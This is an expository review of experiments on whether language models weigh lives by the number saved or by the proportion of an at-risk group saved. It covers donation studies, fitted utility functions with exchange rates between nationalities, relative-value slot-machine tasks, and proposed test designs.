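Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which language models value the same number of lives saved from at-risk groups of different sizes, so whether models show proportion dominance is still unknown. The closest experiments on lives vary how many people are in need but don't state how many a donation would help. Other experiments hold the benefit constant and vary the total, as a direct test would, but they use money instead of lives.

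### Donations as the number in need grows

One of the ten experiments in *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which tested 16 models, comes closest to a direct test on lives. Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give some or all of it, in whole dollars, to Save the Children. He then described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million children in Mali facing severe hunger.

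The average donation was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food in either case, so a model that assumed it would help the same number of children in both would be showing a reference-group effect. But the models may have assumed different numbers for different prompts, for example that $5 could rescue a single child but would not help anyone much in a famine.

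Raiyan calls the decline in donations psychophysical numbing. But if donations reflected concern for everyone in need, numbing would make them rise more and more slowly as the number in need grew, not fall. Numbing predicts a fall only if the models were valuing the difference their money would make, as in the concave-deaths account. The mixed formula also predicts a fall.

The decline was also small. A power function through the two averages falls by about 0.02 percent for every 1 percent increase in the number in need, compared with 0.11 percent for the students' benefit ratings in the plane experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. This comparison is very rough, because the number in need may affect a choice among six dollar amounts differently from a rating between 0 and 8.

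Some models didn't respond to the number at risk at all. The logarithm of that number accounted for 6 percent of the variation in donations across all the models, 33 percent for LLaMA 3 70B, and none for Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3-235B. Granite's donations may already have been close to the maximum, since in another experiment it gave almost the full $5 whatever the description. Adding a comparison, such as saying that 100,000 children would fill a football stadium, raised donations somewhat for the largest groups but did not remove the decline.

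The single child had a name, Amara, so an identified-victim effect could explain part of the drop. That part is probably small, because in another of Raiyan's experiments, donations fell when the description of a child gave her sex, name and home city as well as her age.

A more serious problem is that Raiyan told the models to answer as a study participant would, so their donations may be predictions of what people would give. A model that predicts a decline in human giving might still recommend the same grant to a charity whatever the size of the famine.

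### One identified child or millions

Raiyan's main experiment compared donations for one identified child in Africa with donations to relieve food shortages affecting millions. It measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. A positive d means the model gave more for the child.

| Model | One identified child | Millions | Cohen's d |
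|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

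Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all came out in early 2026, but their preferences differ in direction. Claude's small preference for the millions was not statistically significant, however. Raiyan collected the replies between March 1 and April 10, 2026, so they don't cover models released later.

Over all 16 models, the effect size (d) was 0.22. Raiyan describes this as about twice the effect in people, citing a meta-analysis that found 0.10 for a single identified victim. But the gap depends on the sampling settings. The effect was 0.24 over 876 replies with randomness turned off and 0.10, the same as in people, over 2,850 replies with some randomness. In GPT-OSS-120B, the effect reversed direction, from −0.39 with randomness off to 2.64 with it on. The human figure is also in dispute, since a large replication found no effect on hypothetical donations.

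None of this isolates the reference group, because identification and the proportion saved change together, as they did for Jessica McClure.

Another experiment separately varied how many children were in danger at a medical center, one or eight, and how much personal detail the models read about them. Without personal detail, the average donation was $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. With names and life stories, it was $3.60 for one and $3.59 for eight.

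If a donation would help everyone described, the proportion saved is 100 percent in both cases. A purely relative value function predicts equal donations, as in the detailed version, while an absolute one predicts larger donations for eight children. However, a model that ignores the numbers would also give equal amounts. A third condition, in which the donation treats one child out of eight, would help distinguish these explanations.

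Raiyan also had models divide $5 between a named child, Rokia, and a general fund for a food crisis affecting millions. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. The larger gift to Rokia resembles a preference for the higher proportion, but it isn't strictly proportion dominance, because nothing in the prompt indicates that giving to her would save fewer people. Naming her could also have increased her share.

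A model that can explain proportion dominance might still show it, since knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. When Raiyan asked about the identified-victim effect, the models described it correctly about 94 percent of the time. But reading about the research before donating did not change their gifts to identified children, and it lowered their gifts to the millions by about 18 cents.

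### The same saving on a cheap or an expensive item

Shopping problems can have the same design as a direct test, with the amount saved in place of s and the price in place of N. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, people imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one. A distant branch of the store sells one of them for less, and the saving is the same whichever item is discounted. In the original study, 68 percent would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 29 percent for the discount on the expensive one. A much larger replication, Many Labs 2, found 49 and 32 percent.

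Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, put this problem to GPT-3.5, now mainly of historical interest. The model chose to travel in all 1,040 replies, 520 for each version. Reversing the order of the options changed almost nothing.

The result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 ignored proportions. Someone who cares only about the amount saved would answer both versions alike, but so would someone who gives weight to the percentage and still finds the saving worth the trip in both cases. A smaller saving or a longer trip might have revealed a difference.

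Such uniform answers prevented the planned analysis in six of the 14 studies that Park and colleagues repeated. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the other eight. One was the less-is-better effect, in which an expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. People judge the gift by its position within its category, much as they might judge a rescue by the share of people it saves. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 9.25 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2. Much of that gap reflects how little the model's answers varied.

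A later study did find an effect in the shopping problem. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans and built a "digital twin" of each by giving GPT-4.1-mini that person's answers to hundreds of questions. They then had the model answer further questions as each person. Like the people they imitated, the twins were more willing to drive to another store when the same discount was a larger percentage of the price.

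This is the clearest evidence that a language model can produce a reference-group effect when the amount saved stays fixed, but it concerns money, and the model was imitating people. The problem is also famous, so GPT-4.1-mini's training data probably included accounts of it.

The twins don't seem to capture which people show the effect. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to the shopping problem with those of their twins, built on six other models, and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.03, including for DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Twins built on these models could still match the average human response, but they would be almost useless for predicting how a particular person weighs proportions.

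### Percentages and group sizes

The survey behind the twins also includes two questions about saving lives, labeled "proportion dominance." In *Proportion dominance 1A*, a $300 fire extinguisher in every car would save the 150 people who would otherwise die each year in a type of car fire. In *Proportion dominance 1B* it would save 98 percent of the 150, and in *Proportion dominance 1C* 95 percent. Each person sees one version and rates their support. The second question, starting with *Proportion dominance 2A*, has the same three versions for a seatbelt that would protect 500 drivers.

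Like the similar airport-safety experiment, these questions never vary the size of the reference group, so they can't show a reference-group effect. Toubia and colleagues' table of replications covers 16 other experiments but not these two. One change could make the questions a direct test, such as describing an extinguisher that saves 150 people out of either 200 or 20,000 who would otherwise die.

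*Does Chat-GPT display scope insensitivity?* informally tested GPT-3.5 with a company problem that makes each affected employee lose one day of work a week. The author asked what share of revenue the company should spend on solving it, and varied the percentage of employees affected over a wider range. Above 25 percent, the answer did not change. When the author asked all the questions in one conversation, however, the suggested spending rose with the percentage.

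Changing the percentage here also changes the number of people affected, so the test can't show which of the two matters more. It suggests that a model can respond weakly even to a percentage when there is nothing to compare that percentage with. This is some evidence against the idea that proportions are easy to judge on their own, at least for this old model.

Other researchers have asked models to choose between saving a smaller group and a larger one. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), more capable models relied more on the consequences of each option when the groups differed in size. Models can justify an option in such dilemmas by saying that it saves the most lives.

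If a model treats each group as its own reference group, each option saves 100 percent of its group, and a purely relative value function gives no reason to choose the larger one. A preference for the larger group would then be evidence against such a function. It would still be compatible with a formula that combines number and proportion, because the proportions are equal and only the numbers differ. A model that always saves five people instead of one could still prefer saving 225 of 300 people to saving 230 of 920.

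### Whether models' biases match people's in size

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, give good reason to doubt that models copy human biases faithfully. The reference-group effect in models may therefore differ in size from the one in human experiments. The study compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule.

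The models were more altruistic than people in the first kind of dilemma. In the second, they showed a stronger omission bias, more often favoring doing nothing over acting. Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias in a second study with 490 people. Every model in that study except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the choice was worded, a bias that people did not share.

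Even omission bias is not always larger in models than in people. Toubia and colleagues asked people and their language-model twins about a vaccine that kills 5 percent of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10 percent. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. The models and instructions differed between these studies, and the twins may have been unusually favorable to medical treatment. Still, if a bias can be larger in models than in people in some tests and almost absent in others, a human estimate of proportion dominance is a poor guide to any particular model.

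*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects in published psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than in people, and some appeared where the original study had found nothing. These results make it more likely that a model will show a reference-group effect, but finding one would not establish that it is the same size as in people.

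Some models react more strongly than people to details in a moral scenario. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a decision about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people's judgments shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs. A model might also overreact to a prompt that emphasizes the number of people left without help.

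Evidence also suggests that models can make different kinds of errors from people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested seven older models on tasks from cognitive psychology. The models made many mistakes, but often not the ones people make, and their answers varied between attempts. In more recent tests, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that models tended to err in the opposite direction from the human bias, except on anchoring.

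### Training, model size and reasoning

Raiyan argues that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions strengthens the identified-victim effect, because Cohen's d was 1.38 for the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 70B and 0.47 for its base version. But the tuned model gave the child $0.99 more than it gave the millions, only slightly above the base model's $0.86. Much of the difference in d therefore comes from the tuned model's more uniform answers. It always gave the child the maximum of $5, so the limit may also have hidden a larger preference.

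In the smaller LLaMA 3 pair, the tuned version answered $5 every time, and the base version often failed to answer in the required format. That leaves only one usable pair, which is too few to tell how fine-tuning affects proportion dominance.

Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to details that should be irrelevant. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether presenting a purchase as pleasurable or practical changed how often models chose a premium product. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to this framing than the two smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters was about three times as sensitive as the one with 4 billion.

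The evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, gave more to the millions, while DeepSeek V3, which does not, gave more to the identified child. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four families and found that the reasoning models were no less biased in any family. On the paper's bias scale, the reasoning models scored an average of 0.03 higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.07.

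What a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons. Raiyan tested this by adding different instructions to the same donation task and comparing 8,238 replies. Without an instruction to reason, the models gave identified children 17 cents more than the millions. When he told them to think step by step about the situation, the number of people they could help, and the most effective use of the money, the gap grew to 42 cents. When he told them to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare, they gave the millions 8 cents more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

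Raiyan suggests that a model writing out its reasoning may produce one sympathetic sentence after another, each making the next more likely. He did not examine the reasoning to test this. The result contrasts with Mata's finding in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* that people who gave up lives to save a higher proportion tended to deliberate less.

Reasoning could strengthen or weaken proportion dominance. A model may rate a program poorly after writing that it would reach only 2 percent of the victims, but may rate two programs equally after writing down the same number of survivors for each. Researchers who include a reasoning condition should therefore save the reasoning and check which of these comparisons it contains.

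## Whether value functions fitted to language models are relative or absolute

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, including some with saved lives, and fitted value functions to the choices. These functions are absolute in form because they depend only on the number of lives saved. But the prompts didn't say how many lives were at risk, so the functions would look the same if the models valued the proportion saved. Experiments with imaginary slot machines separate relative from absolute value, and they show that models give some weight to both.

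### From choices to a curve

Each prompt in *Utility Engineering* described two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The 500 outcomes in the main set ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

They then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that the value of an outcome varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

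P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 percent of the time. The fitting procedure finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then asked about pairs that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

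For lives, the researchers added a second step. They estimated a utility for each quantity, such as a certain number of lives in one country, and then drew a curve through the estimates:

U(s) = k ln s + c

"Utility Engineering" fits a logarithmic utility curve, with slope k and constant c, separately for each country. On each curve, every doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. The points where two countries' curves have equal utility give an exchange rate between their lives. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

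Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. But they dropped any category whose fit had a mean squared error above 0.05, which is part of why the curves behind the published exchange rates fit well.

### What a good fit to the count leaves open

None of the 20 example outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues list states how many people were at risk. One, a 10 percent decline in global poverty rates, gives a proportion without a count. The outcomes used to calculate the exchange rates give a quantity and a category, such as lives in Japan, but no reference group.

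Without a stated reference group, the curve cannot distinguish an absolute value function from a relative one. Suppose that U is the logarithm of the value V in the mixed formula. Then

U = (a + b) ln s − b ln N

If the model's implicit N is the same in every prompt, the last term becomes part of the constant c. A purely relative value function gives U = ln s − ln N, a logarithmic curve with a slope of 1. The concave-deaths account gives almost the same curve when s is small compared with N. All three functions could therefore fit the data equally well.

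The model might instead infer a larger disaster from a larger rescue. If the inferred N grew with the square root of s, a purely relative function would still produce a logarithmic curve, with a slope of 0.5. The curve would be flat only if N grew in proportion to s, because the proportion saved would then be constant. The rising curves therefore rule out little more than a purely relative function combined with an N proportional to s.

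Unstated reference groups could also affect the exchange rates between countries, since a model might measure the lives saved against each country's population. Under the mixed formula, American and Japanese rescues are equally valuable when

s_US / s_Japan = (N_US / N_Japan)^(b/(a+b))

Population size alone cannot explain the exchange rates. The United States has nearly three times as many people as Japan, so even under a purely relative value function, one Japanese life would be worth fewer than three American lives. Chinese lives would also be worth less than American lives under such a function, but they are worth more in GPT-4o's fitted curves.

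### How stable the fitted utilities are

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and phrasings, and in the middle of long software-engineering transcripts. GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across these versions. But utilities can correlate highly over many outcomes even when the ratio between the utilities of two similar outcomes changes a lot, which is the kind of change a reference-group effect would produce.

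One critic reran the lives experiment with the released code and found that the exchange rates changed when each option also stated who died. The original options stated only who was saved. In the critic's version, one option might be "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die" and the other the reverse. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The critic suggested that models may read the original options as two pieces of news and judge which is more welcome, instead of deciding whom to save.

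The paper's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should not be identical. He agreed that a model has no single utility function, and said that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1:1.

In the critic's version, both options have the same total at risk, 1,100 people in this example. If a model treats each religion as its own reference group, each option saves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. On either reading, the proportion saved doesn't vary independently of the number, so this experiment can't detect a reference-group effect either. It does show that mentioning the people left to die can change the fitted values severalfold.

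Forced choices can also create the appearance of a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a five-point scale, and the model chose the neutral midpoint for every pair. On a four-point scale, which has no midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time.

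Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method already allows for indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as an even split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. Averaging works well for models that express indifference by favoring a letter, but it doesn't rule out a slight preference that appears only when the format has no neutral answer.

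Exchange rates also differ between models. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium applied a similar method to later models and found that only Grok 4 Fast valued lives about equally across race and sex.

### Relative value in slot-machine tasks

An experiment can distinguish relative from absolute value if the two predict different choices. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, adapted such an experiment from research on human learning. They told models to win as much money as possible from eight imaginary slot machines, which came in four fixed pairs. The average payouts were $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the fourth.

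The model chose from each pair five times. After every choice, the researchers added the payouts of both machines to a record in the prompt. In the transfer test, the model then chose from each of the 28 possible pairs of machines without learning the results. One of these choices was between the $18 machine, which had been the better of its original pair, and the $21 machine, the worse of its original pair. A model would choose the $21 machine if it had learned absolute values and the $18 machine if it had learned only relative ones.

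Of the four models tested, only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B learned the original pairs well enough for further analysis. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the machine with the higher payout in 30 runs of each version.

| What the prompt contained | $21 over $18 | $27 over $24 | $33 over $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts of each pair listed together | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| The same, with the difference spelled out | 3% | 3% | 3% |
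| Each payout on its own line | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| A request to estimate the winnings first | 97% | 100% | 80% |

With the ordinary record, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the machine that paid $3 less. It still took some account of the amounts, since it chose the $33 machine over the $18 one 90 percent of the time. Llama 2 70B chose almost at random between machines that differed by $3. When the record included the differences (for example, that one machine had paid "4 dollars more" than the other), Llama chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs.

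*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) extended the research to five tasks and four models, the most advanced being a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Each model did each task 30 times with the ordinary record and 30 times with the differences spelled out, for 1,200 runs in all. Spelling out the differences raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent but lowered it on the transfer test from 77 to 73 percent. In the eight-machine task described above, a perfect player would choose the machine with the higher relative value in 62.5 percent of transfer choices. The models chose it 72 percent of the time with the ordinary record and 93 percent with the differences spelled out.

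The researchers then fitted value functions to these choices. In the most general one, the value of a payout is

v = (1 − ω) × absolute + ω × relative

The absolute term places the payout between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far in the whole task. The relative term places it between the lowest and highest in the current round, so with two machines the better payout scores 1 and the worse scores 0. The weight ω is 0 for a purely absolute learner and 1 for a purely relative one. After each round, the estimated value Q of a machine moves part of the way toward the latest payout's value:

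new Q = Q + α(v − Q)

where α is the learning rate. The machine with the higher Q is more likely to be chosen.

The average payouts give a rough estimate of how large ω, the weight on relative value, must be to reverse a choice. On a scale from $15 to $36, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21 and a relative value of 1, and the $21 machine has an absolute value of 6/21 and a relative value of 0. The $18 machine has the higher combined value than the $21 machine when ω is above 0.125, and than the $33 machine when ω is above about 0.42.

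The fitted ω averaged 0.11 across tasks and models with the ordinary record and 0.26 when the differences were stated explicitly. So the models mostly learned absolute values, but the relative part was large enough to reverse close choices.

Hayes and colleagues compared eight versions of the learning model, which combined either a purely absolute or a mixed value function with one or two learning rates and one or two settings for how consistently choices followed Q. On a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, the mixed function scored best more often than the absolute one in four of the five tasks. Fitting the versions to 29 runs and predicting the thirtieth gave very similar results.

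The method was also tested on choices simulated from each version. It identified the version that had produced them 66 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. When it picked the wrong version, that version usually still had the right value function.

The second learning rate offers another explanation for part of the bias, but not all of it. It lets a learner give more weight to results that confirm its expectations, which favors machines that did well in their original pairs even if the learner values payouts absolutely. In the fifth task, where every machine paid either one point or nothing, the absolute function was more often the better fit.

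The bias can appear without chat training. Gemma 7B, which was not trained to chat, chose the machine with the higher relative value 91 percent of the time when the record stated the differences and 61 percent of the time when it did not. Gemma and the four main models are now old, so the size of ω in current models is unknown.

### Why learned rewards are weak evidence about lives

The "relative value" of a payout is its position among the payouts in one round, whereas the proportion saved is the number of people rescued divided by the number in danger. A model could rank payouts against each other without giving any weight to the number of people at risk. In this respect, the slot-machine results are closer to range normalization and decision by sampling, where value depends on the other quantities a person sees.

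A model in the slot-machine task also has to work out each machine's value from a long record, whereas the number saved in a rescue vignette appears in a single sentence. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to estimate its winnings almost eliminated the bias, which suggests that the bias came partly from failing to calculate the absolute values. A model doesn't have to calculate the number of lives saved when it is stated, so the bias could be weaker for rescues. But spelling out the differences strengthened the bias, and stating the percentage saved could do the same.

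An ω of 0.26 also does not imply any particular value of b, because the slot-machine formula adds relative and absolute value, whereas the mixed formula for rescues multiplies powers of the number and the proportion.

### Models trained on human choices

Another approach is to train a language model to predict what people choose. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents one such model as a foundation model of human cognition. The model is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts human behavior remarkably well, but raises concerns about taking this as a sign that its workings resemble human thought.

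A researcher could give Centaur the rescue choices and fit a value function to its answers. A positive b would be a prediction about people, which an experiment with people could test. The result would not show how an ordinary assistant values lives.

### Predicting choices about new reference groups

No published study appears to have fitted a function of both s and N to a language model's choices about lives. The 12 rescues in the prompt table form 66 pairs, which would be enough to start. For each pair, the researcher can assume that

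log odds of choosing A = κ × (log V_A − log V_B)

where κ measures how consistently the choices follow value. The three candidate functions then need only one or two fitted numbers each:

| Value function | log V | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | log s | κ |
| Mixed | log s − r log N | κ and r |
| Concave deaths | log(N^g − (N − s)^g) | κ and g |

The number r is the ratio b/(a+b). The two longer formulas reduce to the absolute function when r is 0 or g is 1, so they will always fit the choices used for fitting at least as well as the absolute function does. A fair comparison has to use choices that were not used for fitting.

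The researcher should set aside every choice that involves one reference group, such as 64,000 people, fit the functions to the remaining choices, and score the probabilities they give to the choices set aside. Setting aside a random tenth of the choices is not enough, because the same four reference groups would appear in both sets. Repeating the test for each group gives four scores per function. The test is harder when the smallest or largest group is left out, because the functions must predict beyond the range they were fitted to. The random-utility model in *Utility Engineering* could not be tested this way, because it estimates a separate utility for each outcome and has none for a rescue that was not in the data it was fitted to.

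Pairs that save equal numbers are the most informative about r. Suppose κ is 2 and r is 0.1, and the model chooses between saving 800 of 4,000 people and 800 of 256,000. The mixed formula predicts it will choose the smaller group 70 percent of the time, while the absolute function predicts an even split. The researcher can also offer a neutral answer for these pairs. If the model always chooses the neutral answer, as GPT-4o did for countries, the forced choices may exaggerate how much N matters.

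*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a simple design that would suit this test. It uses the same question as Mazeika and colleagues but compares each statement in a graded series with one fixed statement, with and without reasoning. For rescues, the fixed statement could be saving 800 of 16,000 people, and the series could be saving 800 people from groups of increasing size.

When r and g are both 0.5, the mixed and concave-deaths formulas rank the options the same way in most choices where the proportions are small. But when the choice is between saving 3,200 of 4,000 people and saving 30,000 of 256,000, the mixed formula ranks saving the 30,000 higher, while the concave-deaths formula ranks saving the 3,200 higher.

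If the effect is weak, the mixed and concave-deaths formulas are much harder to tell apart. With r at 0.1 and g at 0.9, the mixed formula switches to the larger group once that group offers more than about 4,850 survivors, and the concave-deaths formula switches at about 5,150. Only choices in which the larger group offers between 4,850 and 5,150 survivors would distinguish them, although both would still differ clearly from the absolute function, which switches at 3,200.

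The researcher should fit the functions separately to prompts with and without the percentage saved. In the slot-machine tasks, spelling out the comparison more than doubled the weight on relative value, so the same model's value function could appear nearly absolute without the percentage and clearly mixed with it.
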